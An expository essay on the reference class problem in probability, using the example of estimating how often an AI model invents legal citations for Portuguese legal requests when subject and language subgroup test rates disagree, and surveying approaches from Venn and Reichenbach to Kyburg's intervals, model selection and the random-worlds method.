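# Estimating how a deployed AI model will behave when its subgroup test results disagree

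## When one request falls under several failure rates

Before an AI model is released, and often afterwards, testers run it on a fixed set of prompts, called a test suite, and count how often it does something unwanted. This gives a failure rate for the whole suite and, since testers usually label each prompt by subject, language or format, a rate for each label. Testers use these rates to predict how the model will behave for its users. Prediction is fairly simple when a request carries one label with one rate. But many requests carry two or more labels with very different rates, and often nobody has tested the combination. Philosophers have discussed the general form of this difficulty, the reference class problem, since the 1860s. A single case belongs to several classes with different frequencies, and it is unclear how to derive one probability for the case from them.

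Suppose a model is tested on 4,000 prompts and invents a source (a judgment, article or book that does not exist) in 200 of its answers. The test includes 500 prompts about law and 500 in Portuguese, but none that are both. A user then asks, in Portuguese, how much notice a landlord must give a tenant.

| Prompts | Number | Answers with an invented source | Rate | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,000 | 200 | 5% | 0.053 |
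| Legal | 500 | 60 | 12% | 0.136 |
| Portuguese | 500 | 10 | 2% | 0.020 |
| Neither | 3,000 | 130 | 4.3% | 0.045 |
| Both | 0 | none | unknown | unknown |

The 5% is the base rate, the rate of the behaviour over all items. The 12% for legal prompts and the 2% for Portuguese prompts are subgroup rates. Portuguese legal requests are the overlap of the two subgroups, and this suite contains none. The last column restates each rate p as odds, p/(1 − p). On legal prompts the model invents a source 60 times and refrains 440 times, so the odds are 60/440, or 0.136. Odds make it easy to express the effect of a feature as a multiplier. The odds for legal prompts are about 2.6 times those for the whole suite, and the odds for Portuguese prompts are about 0.39 times those for the whole suite.

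The tenant could use a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that the coming answer will contain an invented source. *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (Devanesan, 2023) explains that philosophers often measure credences by bets. Roughly, someone with a credence of 0.12 regards 12 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the answer fails. The simplest way to get a credence from a frequency is direct inference, which sets the credence about an individual case equal to the frequency in a class that contains it. This is hard to fault when only one frequency is available, but here it gives 0.05, 0.12 or 0.02, depending on the class, and the testers counted each of them correctly.

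### One answer, many answers, any answer

People who argue about such figures are often predicting different things. One person may be predicting whether the answer this tenant is about to receive will contain an invented source. Another may be predicting what share of all answers to Portuguese legal requests will contain one, or whether the model will ever invent a source over some period of use.

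Suppose Ana is certain that the share of answers that fail is 7%, while Bruno thinks it equally likely to be 2% or 12%. Both give the tenant's answer a 7% chance of failing, since half of 2% plus half of 12% is 7%. But Ana expects around 70 failures in the next thousand such answers, while Bruno expects either around 20 or around 120 and would be astonished by 70. If failures occur independently at a fixed rate, Ana's credence that the next hundred answers will include at least one failure is 1 − 0.93^100, or 99.9%, while Bruno's is about 93%.

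A credence about one answer may be all the tenant needs, but it isn't enough for planning. A law firm deciding how many citations to check by hand needs to know the share of answers that fail and how uncertain that share is. For a developer who wants to promise that the model never invents a source, the dispute between 2% and 12% hardly matters, because even at 2% the chance of at least one failure in a hundred independent answers is 87%.

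### Venn's traveller to Madeira

The logician John Venn described the underlying problem in a book on probability first published in 1866. He observed that any person or event has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Inspecting the individual does not reveal which class to use. His example is John Smith, a man of thirty who lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 in 100 men of that age survive another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 cancer patients.

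Venn thought the problem mild when one class contains the other. An English-language legal request would be such a case, because legal prompts are part of the suite. Most people would use the 12% rate for legal prompts over the 5% rate for the whole suite because it is more specific, provided the legal group is large enough to give a stable rate. Venn called the problem aggravated when the classes only partly overlap. In his example, nine in ten Englishmen are harmed by living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives (people with tuberculosis of the lungs) benefit from it. The two rates therefore give conflicting answers about whether John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, should go.

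Both statistics can be true at once because each is an average over a mixed group. Consumptive Englishmen might nearly all die in Madeira or nearly all recover, and the outcomes of the other members could leave each group's average unchanged. This also applies to the test results. If 4,000 real requests matched the suite's totals and ten of them were both legal and Portuguese, all ten could fail or none could. If all ten fail, the other 490 Portuguese requests contain no failures and the other 490 legal requests contain 50. If none fails, the other Portuguese requests contain 10 failures and the other legal requests contain 60. Either way, the failure rate is 2% for Portuguese and 12% for law.

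Venn concluded that nothing follows about John Smith himself, because statistics describe what happens on average in a series of similar cases, and Smith belongs to two such series. He conceded that anyone forced to choose would go by the state of the man's lungs and ignore his birthplace, but pointed out that this relies on medical knowledge from outside the tables. Someone might similarly argue that a request's subject affects how often the model invents sources more than its language does, since legal questions invite citations. That is a sensible guess, but it also relies on outside knowledge, and the test results are not evidence for or against it.

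Hans Reichenbach gave the problem what later writers took as its standard wording in 1949. He wrote that to find the probability of an individual future event, one must first place it in a suitable class, but that it "may be incorporated in many reference classes, from which different probabilities will result" (quoted in Devanesan). Reichenbach held that probabilities are frequencies, so one might hope that the problem disappears under other interpretations of probability.

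Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued against that hope. He stated the problem for any proposition, without mentioning frequencies. For example, the proposition that the tenant's answer will contain an invented source has one probability given that the request is about law, another given that it is in Portuguese, and another given only that it is a request to this model. There may be as many of these conditional probabilities as there are ways to describe the request. We still lack an unconditional probability, one that doesn't depend on how the request is described.

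Hájek separated two problems that this raises. The metaphysical problem is whether there is any fact about which number is the probability of the event. The epistemological problem is which of the conditional probabilities a person should use to guide belief and action. He thought the metaphysical problem disappears once we accept that probability is always relative to some condition, because there is then no single probability to find. The epistemological problem remains, because a tenant who knows that 12% is correct relative to law and 2% is correct relative to Portuguese still has to decide how far to trust the citation.

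Conditioning on everything one knows about the request may not settle which failure rate to use. In *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* (2023), Hájek compares the difficulty with one that faced the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted each probability to rest on a person's total evidence. Intuitively, the right class is the one that all the relevant evidence picks out, but it is unclear which evidence is relevant without already having probabilities. The example is circular in the same way, because finding out whether Portuguese makes a difference to legal requests would require comparing the failure rate of Portuguese legal requests, which is unknown, with that of other legal requests.

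### Why it does not help to call the number a credence

Some writers have tried to avoid this problem by treating the probability as a degree of belief, or credence. In a 2020 article on evidence-based medicine, Jonathan Fuller argued that a doctor who gives a patient a 10% risk of stroke is best understood as reporting a credence. Devanesan accepts that doctors have credences but denies that this reinterpretation solves the problem.

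His argument begins with the most permissive view of credences, that of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. This view requires only coherence, meaning that a person's credences must obey the rules of probability. Someone may hold a credence of 0.99 that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they also hold a credence of 0.01 that it will not, and no evidence could show them to be wrong. Such credences avoid the reference class problem because they need not reflect anything about strokes or citations, which also makes them useless to a doctor or a tenant.

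So some further rule must tie credences to the world. David Lewis proposed the principal principle, on which a person who knows the chance of a single event should adopt it as her credence. Since people rarely know such chances, Devanesan also considers a more practical rule from Helen Beebee and David Papineau, on which the right credence is the probability relative to what the person knows of the set-up. If she knows only a single frequency, this amounts to direct inference. If she knows that the case belongs to several classes with different frequencies, she should, under this rule, take all of them into account, but the rule doesn't specify how, so the reference class problem returns as a problem about forming credences.

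Devanesan gives the example of a patient who takes two drugs. Doctors know what each drug does alone, but together the effects might add up, cancel out or do harm. An interaction is an effect that appears when two features combine and that can't be seen in either feature's own rate. The tenant's request might involve an interaction that makes invented citations more or less likely. The model might invent judgments if it has read few Portuguese ones, or cite nothing if it tends to answer Portuguese questions briefly.

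Devanesan concludes that without evidence about how the drugs interact, a person cannot rationally adopt any credence, because there is no procedure for arriving at one. This is probably too strong. He himself says that people could not safely leave home if they were unable to form reasonably accurate credences from several sources of information. A person could arrive at a credence by averaging over the possible interactions, by assuming no more interaction than the data require, or by learning from other pairs of features how large interactions tend to be. Each of these procedures adds an assumption, and the disagreement is over which assumptions a reasonable person may make. But Devanesan is right that calling an estimate a "credence" does not provide the assumption needed to reach it.

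### How high the rate in the overlap can be

Some limits on the unknown rate follow by arithmetic, whatever one thinks about probability. Picture again 4,000 real requests with the suite's totals: 500 legal requests with 60 failures and 500 Portuguese requests with 10 failures, some of the requests being both. Every failure in the overlap is also a failure on a Portuguese request, and there are only 10 of those. The overlap therefore contains at most 10 failures. In general terms,

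rate in the overlap ≤ min{P(failure and legal), P(failure and Portuguese)} / P(overlap).

The two probabilities in the numerator are 60/4,000, or 1.5%, and 10/4,000, or 0.25%. Given the smaller one, the result depends only on how common Portuguese legal requests are.

| Overlap as a share of requests | Requests out of 4,000 | Highest possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% or less | 10 or fewer | 100% |
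| 0.5% | 20 | 50% |
| 1.5% | 60 | 16.7% |
| 5% | 200 | 5% |

The numerator comes from a rule that George Boole published in 1854, as *Fréchet Inequalities* (Mueller and Pearl, 2019) recounts. Under this rule, the number of things that are both x and y is at most the smaller of the number that are x and the number that are y. Boole also gave a lower limit, the sum of the two numbers minus the total. Maurice Fréchet showed in 1935 that no narrower limits exist if we know only the two separate probabilities. Knowing the base rate does not help here either, because the requests outside both subgroups can account for whatever failures remain.

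The lower limit doesn't help the tenant. The model answers 440 of the 500 legal requests well, so an overlap of up to 440 requests could contain no failures. The overlap would have to contain failures only if it made up more than 11% of all requests, in which case nearly every legal request would be in Portuguese.

If subject and language were unrelated, Portuguese legal requests would make up 12.5% of 12.5%, or about 1.6%, of the total, and the ceiling on their failure rate would be 16%. That rules out a disastrous interaction, but rates of 2%, 5% and 12% all remain possible. The ceiling drops below 12% only if Portuguese legal requests make up more than about 2.1% of the total.

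This ceiling depends on a generous reading of the test results, in which 12% and 2% are the failure rates for all legal and all Portuguese requests, and each group has the same share of real requests as of the suite. But the testers' legal prompts included none in Portuguese. If they had drawn 4,000 requests at random from a stream in which 1.5% were both, they would have expected about 60 in the overlap, and the chance of drawing none is negligible. They must have collected the two groups separately, so the groups' equal size reflects a decision about how many prompts to write. On a strict reading, the 12% applies only to legal prompts in other languages and the 2% only to Portuguese prompts on other subjects, so there is no ceiling and the failure rate in the overlap could be anything from 0 to 100%.

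### What changes when the individual can be run again

In Venn's example, John Smith goes to Madeira once and either dies there or survives. Venn thought it best to collect separate figures for consumptive Englishmen, which would replace the tables for Englishmen and for consumptives in cases like Smith's. An insurance office might need decades to collect enough of these figures, whereas a developer can write Portuguese legal prompts to test a model in an afternoon.

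The developer can also submit the tenant's exact question many times. Language models normally choose each next word partly at random, so the answers vary, and the share with an invented source estimates the chance of failure for that one request. Devanesan notes that a frequency is a good guide to the individual case when the cases are all alike, as with a hundred tosses of one die, and a poor guide when they differ, as patients do. The failure rate from submitting one prompt a hundred times is like a frequency from tossing the die, while the rate across five hundred different legal prompts is more like a frequency across patients, although only the prompts differ and the model stays the same.

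This also makes Hájek's metaphysical problem less serious. The full text that the model receives, its weights and the software settings together determine a probability for every possible answer, and so for the set of answers that contain an invented source. That probability is still conditional, but a developer can write down the conditions completely and reproduce them, whereas no description of John Smith is nearly that complete.

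The obstacle is the labor of checking answers, because somebody who reads Portuguese and knows where to find judgments has to look up every citation. This is manageable for a single overlap. With 200 new prompts and a true rate near 7%, the standard error of the estimate is about 1.8 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 2% from 12%. But 20 subjects and 20 languages make 400 pairs, and 200 prompts for each would mean checking 80,000 answers, twenty times the original suite. Testing each pair in ten formats would raise that to 800,000. Even then, the tenant's message would have features that no tester had thought to vary. It might be three lines long, for instance, and get the name of the statute wrong.

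## Picking one subgroup and using its rate

When nobody has tested the combination, the simplest approach is to use one of the measured rates as the credence. Reichenbach's rule was to choose the rate for the narrowest class "for which suitable statistics can be compiled" (quoted in Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues, 1996, *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*). Most later proposals either refine this rule or try to replace it.

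The method is to list the classes that contain the case, drop those without reliable statistics, and use the rate for the narrowest one left. One class is narrower than another if it lies wholly inside the other. For an English-language question about tenancy, this gives the 12% rate for legal prompts, which most people would choose anyway.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg turned the rule into a procedure on a table in *Objective Probability* (2013). Each class has a row with its rate, and a row stays only if its class lies inside every other class that has a different rate. For the tenant's question in Portuguese, the table starts with three rows: 5% for all prompts, 12% for legal ones and 2% for Portuguese ones. The first row is removed because the whole suite doesn't lie inside either subgroup. The other two are removed because their rates differ and neither subgroup lies inside the other.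 No row is left, so the procedure gives no credence. Reichenbach accepted this result and, according to Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, advised people in this position to form no judgement about the probability.

### The argument for narrower classes

Philosophers from Venn onwards mostly treated the preference for narrower classes as obvious. Thorn argues for it on grounds of accuracy in *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes*. Suppose a forecaster states a credence that each answer will be a failure and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between that credence and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report the credence they really hold.

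A forecaster who gives every answer in the suite a 5% chance of failing gets a total penalty of 190. One who uses the actual failure rates of the two groups, 12% for legal prompts and 4% for all others, gets 187.2. The improvement is small, but it follows from a result Thorn proves for all proper scoring rules. If a forecaster must give every member of a group the same credence, the group's own frequency always gets the best total score. His comparison covers only policies that treat cases the same when the forecaster can't tell them apart, so it excludes an oracle who knows the outcomes.

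The proof has limits, most of which Thorn points out himself. It concerns total accuracy over all the cases in a group, or expected accuracy for one drawn at random. It assumes that accuracy is measured with a proper scoring rule and that the forecaster knows the frequency in each of the finest classes. For the tenant, the finest class is Portuguese legal requests. The theorem implies that the best credence for that class is its own failure rate, which is unknown, so it gives no reason to prefer 12% to 2%.

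### Which statistics and which classes count

Reichenbach's rule depends on the word "suitable" (or "reliable"), which Bacchus and colleagues think is hard to define. Suppose five of the legal prompts are about patents, and the model invented a source in one of the five answers. The narrowest class for an English-language patent question then has a rate of 20%. Few people would trust a rate based on five answers, but the rule sets no minimum. The narrowest possible class contains only the request itself. Its rate is either 0 or 1, and nobody can know which before reading the answer.

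The rule also needs to restrict what counts as a class. Bacchus and colleagues describe a patient, Eric, who has jaundice, in a population where 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis. The natural credence that Eric has hepatitis is 0.8. But Eric also belongs to the class consisting of himself and all jaundiced patients without hepatitis. This class is narrower and has excellent statistics, which show that almost nobody in it has hepatitis. The rule therefore replaces 0.8 with a number close to 0.

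Anyone can do the same with the test suite. Grouping the tenant's request with the 440 legal requests that the model answered without inventing a source gives a class with a failure rate of at most 1 in 441, or 0.2%. Grouping it with the 60 on which the model did invent one gives a class with a rate of at least 60 in 61, or 98%. Philosophers call such classes gerrymandered.

Kyburg, who according to Thorn was the first to notice the problem, and the philosopher John Pollock both restricted the permitted classes, ruling out those that join two descriptions with "or", such as Eric's. Bacchus and colleagues object that this discards useful information. In their example, Tay-Sachs disease occurs only in two populations, and a doctor might know that 2% of babies across both have it without knowing the rate in either. Excluding "or" classes would prevent the doctor from using the 2% figure.

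On the other hand, allowing classes defined with "or" leads to absurd results even when no individual is named. Thorn adapts an example from Pollock in which at least 90% of birds can fly and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises, so at least 9 in 11 animals that are birds or sea tortoises can fly. Someone who knows nothing else about sea tortoises would then have to conclude that Herman, a sea tortoise, can probably fly. Kyburg and Pollock excluded this class as unsuitable for generalising, but Thorn objects that they gave no test for which classes are suitable.

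Testers can avoid the worst cases without settling the philosophical question if they fix their labels before looking at the outcomes. They will then never create classes like the ones built around the tenant's request, which use the outcomes to decide which answers belong. A milder version of the problem occurs when a tester reads through the failures, notices that several came from short questions naming a statute, and makes such questions a subgroup. That subgroup will have a high failure rate partly because of how the tester chose it.

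### Kyburg's intervals

In his theory of evidential probability, Kyburg deals with small classes by replacing each rate with an interval. The five patent prompts, with one failure, give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 72%, and the 500 legal prompts give about 9% to 15%. Kyburg says two intervals conflict if neither lies inside the other. When they conflict and one class contains the other, he uses the interval from the narrower class, just as Reichenbach favored the narrower class. When one interval lies inside the other, he uses the tighter interval, even if it comes from the broader class, which is called the strength rule.

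In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, someone knows that between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, but only that between 0% and 99% of magpies do. Under Reichenbach's rule, the credence that a particular magpie chirps would be between 0% and 99%, which is nearly useless. The strength rule gives 70% to 80%, since the magpie figures give no reason to think that magpies differ from other birds. For the patent question, it gives 9% to 15%. Testers using this rule don't have to decide how many prompts make a class reliable, but they still have to choose a confidence level, and a lower level makes the intervals narrower and conflicts more common.

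The strength rule can leave a credence unchanged when new evidence should change it. In an example from Thorn, 51% of all the balls in a company's urns are red, and one particular ball is in an urn of 100. An inspection shows that 49 of the balls in this urn are white, so at most 51 are red. The urn's interval, 0% to 51%, contains the overall rate of 51%, so the two don't conflict and the credence that the ball is red stays at 0.51. But a reasonable credence must be lower, because 51% is now the highest rate the urn could have.

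Thorn proposes estimating the narrower class's rate from the broader class before making the direct inference. In his example, 25 of the 100 soldiers in a company are non-commissioned officers, and Bill belongs to its ten-person command unit, which contains either two or three of them. Of all the possible groups of ten soldiers with two or three such officers, 51.5% have two and 48.5% have three. The expected share is therefore 24.85%, which becomes the credence that Bill is a non-commissioned officer. The method works well when only one broader class has a known rate. In the tenant's case two do, and the method reproduces the conflict, because Portuguese legal requests have an expected rate of 12% if treated as an arbitrary part of the legal requests and 2% if treated as an arbitrary part of the Portuguese ones.

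### What Kyburg's rules give for the tenant

The 500 Portuguese prompts give an interval of about 1% to 4%, which conflicts with the 9% to 15% for legal prompts. Neither class contains the other, so neither interval takes precedence. Portuguese legal prompts belong to both classes, but nobody has tested them, so their interval runs from 0% to 100%. That interval is the answer because it contains all the others and conflicts with none of them.

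Bacchus and colleagues say that conflicting subgroup rates can leave the probability in Kyburg's system anywhere between 0 and 1, and they consider this a serious defect. They imagine Fred, who has high cholesterol, in a population where 15% of people with high cholesterol get heart disease, so his doctor's credence that he will get it is 0.15. The doctor then learns that Fred is also a heavy smoker and that 9% of heavy smokers get heart disease. Both rates are low, yet the doctor's credence goes from 0.15 to anything between 0 and 1.

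If subject and language are unrelated and the subgroup rates cover the overlap, the overlap's failure rate is at most 16%, which would narrow Kyburg's answer to between 0 and 0.16. If the rates don't cover the overlap, his answer is still between 0 and 1.

Kyburg's critics were describing rules from 1974 and 1983, and he tried at least two ways of doing better. He endorsed the first for a time in the 1980s. Loui (2013), in *Computing Reference Classes*, originally a workshop paper from 1986, explains how it combines two rates x and y into one:

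g(x, y) = xy / (1 − x − y + 2xy).

The formula works like drawing one legal and one Portuguese request at random, many times over, and keeping only the pairs in which both answers fail or neither does. Out of 10,000 pairs, both would fail in 24 and neither in 8,624, so the failure rate among the pairs kept is 24 in 8,648, or 0.28%. This is far below both subgroup rates and the base rate. The formula multiplies the odds of the two rates and leaves out the base rate, so any rate below 50% counts as evidence against a failure, even a rate of 12% in a suite where the average is 5%.

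Kyburg later gave up the rules that give the answer of 0 to 1. In *Evidential Probability* (1991), he preferred an interval that runs from the lowest lower bound of the conflicting intervals to the highest upper bound. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg call this an interval cover in *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (2013). For the tenant it gives 2% to 12%, or about 1% to 15% after allowing for sampling error. Thorn thinks a conclusion of this kind is reasonable. If the rates in two overlapping classes are 0.4 and 0.6 and nothing else is known, he would put the credence between 0.4 and 0.6, and he refers readers to a 2001 book by Kyburg and Choh Man Teng.

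Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg then changed the procedure to stop weak evidence from widening the cover. Suppose the tenant's message also belongs to a third subgroup, very short prompts, which the testers sampled so little that its interval is 5% to 40%. This conflicts with the Portuguese interval, so the 1991 procedure stretches the cover to 1% to 40%. The third interval contains the legal one and is just less precise, so the modified procedure drops it and returns 1% to 15%. With only the two original subgroups, the modification makes no difference.

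### Choosing the class by model selection

A different approach uses the data to choose the class. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, the law professor Edward Cheng (2009) considers a plaintiff who develops cancer after a chemical spill and wants to show that the spill doubled her risk. Her lawyers compare her with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer, while the defendant's lawyers point out that she smokes. Each side picks a class that suits its case. Cheng argues that choosing between classes is the same problem as choosing between statistical models. An estimate from too narrow a class reflects random noise, as an overfitted model does, and an estimate from too broad a class misses real differences, as an underfitted model does.

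Statisticians have formulas for weighing these two errors. According to Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, a reply to Cheng, the one that Cheng recommends is the Akaike information criterion or something similar:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L.

Here k is the number of rates that the model estimates, and L is the probability it gives to the observed results when those rates fit as well as possible. A lower score is better. Each additional rate costs 2 points, so splitting a class in two is worthwhile only if it raises ln L by more than 1. These are the scores for four ways of grouping the 4,000 test prompts:

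| Grouping | Rates estimated (k) | ln L | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts together | 1 | −794.1 | 1,590 |
| Portuguese and other | 2 | −787.3 | 1,579 |
| Legal and other | 2 | −771.3 | 1,547 |
| Legal, Portuguese and neither | 3 | −767.7 | 1,541 |

If one lawyer argued for grouping by subject and another for grouping by language, a judge following Cheng would side with the first, and the tenant's credence would be 12%. Testers could easily run this comparison if they had the outcome and every label for each prompt, because all the groupings must be scored on the same answers. In this simple form, they must also assume that failures are independent.

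The comparison shows only which grouping best predicts the answers in the suite, and the suite has no Portuguese legal prompts. All four scores would be the same whether the model invented a source in every Portuguese legal answer or in none. Grouping by subject scores better than grouping by language because subject matters more across the prompts in the suite. That is some reason to lean towards 12%, but only if one assumes that subject also matters more for Portuguese legal prompts. The best-scoring grouping doesn't help either, because the tenant's request belongs to two of its three groups.

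Cheng doesn't claim to have a general solution. He says nobody knows how to find the single best model, and that courts don't need it because they only have to decide which side's class is better. The econometrician Aris Spanos (2010) objects to using the method even to compare models, arguing that choosing within a family of models fixed in advance "assumes away the problem of model validation". The method will always rank one of the groupings first, even if all of them describe the AI model's behaviour badly.

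Franklin, a mathematician, would rather start with which features are relevant, meaning correlated with the outcome. For him, the right class shares all the relevant features with the case and has enough members for a stable estimate. Subject and language are both relevant in the example, so the right class is Portuguese legal prompts, but the test set has none. Franklin discusses this problem using an old puzzle about a man who is both a Texan and a philosopher, where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires. He calls the puzzle unsolved and thinks the parties may have to argue on other grounds about which feature matters more to wealth. He also mentions cross-validation, in which statisticians leave out each data point in turn and check how well the rest predict it. This can't help the tenant, because there is no Portuguese legal prompt to leave out.

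### Whether to report an interval

The main reason to report 2% to 12% is that the range shows the disagreement. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg say that conflicting evidence ought to weaken a conclusion, which a wider interval does and a single number such as 7% can't. An interval may also be enough to act on. Suppose a law firm spends $10 to check a citation and loses $200 if it misses an invented one. Checking is worth the money if the chance of an invented source is above 5%, and the interval doesn't settle that because 5% falls inside it. If a miss cost $1,000, the threshold would be 1%, and the firm should check because the whole interval is above that.

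With a $200 loss, though, the interval doesn't settle whether to check, because checking is worth the money at 12% but not at 2%. Bacchus and colleagues make this complaint about the interval from 0 to 1, which hardly ever settles a decision. People want a credence because they have to act even when the evidence is inconclusive or conflicting.

The true failure rate in the overlap could also lie well outside the interval, at 30% for instance, as Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg acknowledge in general terms. This makes the interval easy to misread, because it looks like a range for that rate. The interval's width doesn't measure how much testing the developer has done, either. Peden's *Imprecise Probability and the Measurement of Keynes's "Weight of Arguments"* describes Kyburg's suggestion to use the imprecision of his intervals to measure the amount of relevant evidence. But if the developer tested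 another 50,000 prompts in each subgroup, none of them in the overlap, and the rates stayed the same, the interval would still run from 2% to 12%.

An interval that covers both subgroup rates is therefore a fair way to report that they disagree, as long as nobody presents it as a limit on what the model will do. A firm whose break-even point lies between the two rates needs an assumption about how to combine them. Bacchus and colleagues propose one that involves counting possible worlds.

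## Averaging over possible worlds

Bacchus and colleagues consider every possible world that fits a person's evidence, and they set the credence in a claim equal to the share of those worlds in which the claim is true. They call this the random-worlds method. It does not involve choosing a reference class. Both of the tenant's subgroup rates can be part of the evidence at once, since each rules out some worlds.

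Grove, Halpern and Koller, in *Random Worlds and Maximum Entropy*, define a world as a complete description of which individuals have which properties. If there are N requests, a world settles which of them are about law, which are in Portuguese, which get an answer with an invented source, and which one is the tenant's. The method treats all these worlds as equally likely, discards those that contradict the evidence, and computes

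credence = (worlds that fit both the evidence and the claim) / (worlds that fit the evidence).

People rarely know N, but they often know that it is large, so the final credence is the value that this share approaches as N grows.

Treating the worlds as equally likely applies the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The principle goes back to Jacob Bernoulli and Laplace, but it later fell out of favour as a general definition of probability, largely because it leads to paradoxes when the possibilities are infinite or continuous. Bacchus and colleagues think it works well for a finite set of worlds. They also assume that the evidence includes everything the person knows, so nothing else the person knows could make one world more likely than another. Someone who thinks that legal questions invite citations would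 have to add that to the evidence before counting the worlds.

### A count small enough to do by hand

Suppose there are only four requests, all about law, and one of them is the tenant's. One in four legal requests gets an answer with an invented source. Each answer either fails in this way or doesn't, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible worlds. Twelve of them contradict the evidence because they have no failure or more than one. In each of the remaining four, a different answer fails, and in one of them it is the tenant's. The credence that the tenant's answer fails is therefore 1/4, the same as the failure rate.

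If we add a fifth request, about cooking, and have no information on how often such requests fail, there are 32 worlds. Eight of them fit the evidence, and the tenant's answer fails in two of those eight, so the credence that it fails is still 1/4.

The number of possible worlds grows quickly when worlds also include relations between individuals. *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026) also uses the share of worlds in which a rule holds, here to score rules proposed for a knowledge base, a store of facts and rules. Its worked example has only two individuals, three properties and one relation, yet 576 worlds fit the evidence. The proposed rule holds in 425 of them, so it scores 0.74.

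In larger domains, saying that exactly 12% of legal requests fail would unintentionally imply that the number of legal requests is a multiple of 25. Bacchus and colleagues therefore read "12%" as "within some small tolerance of 12%". They let the domain size N grow while the tolerance stays fixed, and only then shrink the tolerance towards zero.

A rate is easily confused with a credence. "About 12% of legal requests fail" is true or false in each world, whereas a credence of 0.12 describes the whole set of worlds. *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (2023) points out that many computer languages that combine logic with probability blur the two. Someone who has observed that four in five friends of smokers also smoke may end up with a rule under which all friends of smokers smoke in four-fifths of the worlds. The same mistake with the test results would be to assume that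 every legal answer fails in 12% of the worlds and none fails in the rest. The tenant's credence would still be 0.12, but a law firm would expect either no invented sources or one in every answer.

### What follows without special rules

Reichenbach had to assume direct inference, but in the random-worlds method it is a theorem. Suppose the evidence is that 12% of legal requests fail and that the tenant's request is about law, with no other information about that request. Bacchus and colleagues group the worlds that fit this evidence so that worlds in the same group differ only in which request is the tenant's. Within a group, each legal request is the tenant's in exactly one world. Since 12% of the legal requests fail, the tenant's answer fails in 12% of the group's worlds. This is true of every group, so the tenant's answer fails in 12% of all the worlds that fit the evidence.

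The method also implies a preference for narrower classes. In one of their examples, 90% of penguins swim, compared with 5% of birds, 30% of animals and 1% of sparrows. Opus is a black penguin with a large nose. The credence that he swims is 0.9, because changing which penguins swim, but not how many, leaves all the other rates unchanged, so each penguin swims in the same share of possible worlds. His colour and nose make no difference, because the evidence contains no swimming rates for black or large-nosed animals. Given only the 5% rate for the whole suite and the 12% rate for legal prompts, the method gives 12% for a question about tenancy, even if the question is three lines long.

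This theorem applies only if every other class with a known rate includes either all of the penguins or none of them. The tenant's two subgroups don't meet that condition.

The gerrymandered classes that are a problem for Reichenbach's rule are not a problem for this method. Almost nobody in the class built around Eric has hepatitis, but this is true in nearly every world, whatever illness Eric has. Adding it to the evidence therefore rules out almost no worlds, so the credence that he has hepatitis stays at 0.8. The method can still use informative statistics about a class defined with "or", because they do rule out worlds. For example, a doctor who knows only that 2% of babies across two populations have Tay-Sachs disease gets a credence of 0.02 for a baby from either population.

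The method also gives the tighter interval that Kyburg's strength rule selects, as long as the classes are nested. If between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, the share of magpies that chirp is nearly the same in almost all worlds, just as a large random handful from a jar has nearly the same mix of colours as the jar. Learning that between 0% and 99% of magpies chirp rules out hardly any worlds, so the credence that a particular magpie chirps stays between 0.7 and 0.8. The estimate for the patent question likewise stays at 9% to 15%.

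Rates for a narrower class can matter even if nobody knows whether the individual belongs to it. Suppose 90% of birds chirp but only 20% of moody magpies do, and Tweety is a magpie who might be moody. A rule that picks one class would leave out the moody magpies and give a credence of 0.9 that Tweety chirps. The random-worlds credence is lower, because Tweety is moody in some of the worlds. Similarly, a very high failure rate on short patent questions would raise the credence that the model will fail a patent question of unknown length, which seems right.

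The method also treats properties as independent if nothing in the evidence connects them. In an example from Grove and colleagues, Eric has a 0.8 chance of hepatitis and a 0.25 chance of blue eyes, so the credence that he has both is 0.2.

### Classes that share almost no members

For conflicting rates, Bacchus and colleagues prove a theorem about classes that have only the individual in question in common. They illustrate it with a well-known puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose a share x of Quakers and a share y of Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon is the only person who is both. The credence that he is a pacifist is then

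xy / [xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)].

If both rates are 0.8, this gives about 0.94. Counting possible worlds gives the same figure when there are five Quakers and five Republicans, Nixon is in both groups, and four people in each group are pacifists. If Nixon is a pacifist, so are three of the other four Quakers, and there are four ways to choose them. There are also four ways to choose the three Republicans, which makes 16 worlds. If Nixon isn't a pacifist, everyone else must be, which makes one world. He is a pacifist in 16 of the 17 worlds, or 94%.

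The general proof works the same way. If a class has n members and r of them have the property, the ratio of arrangements in which Nixon has it to those in which he lacks it is r to n − r, which is the odds for the class. Nixon is the only member the two classes share, so any arrangement of one can be combined with any arrangement of the other that agrees about him, and the odds multiply.

| Rate in one class | Rate in the other | Credence |
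|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% |
| 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 12% | 2% | 0.28% |

A rate of 50% has no effect on the credence. If two rates are on opposite sides of 50%, the resulting credence is between them, but if both are on the same side, it is more extreme than either.

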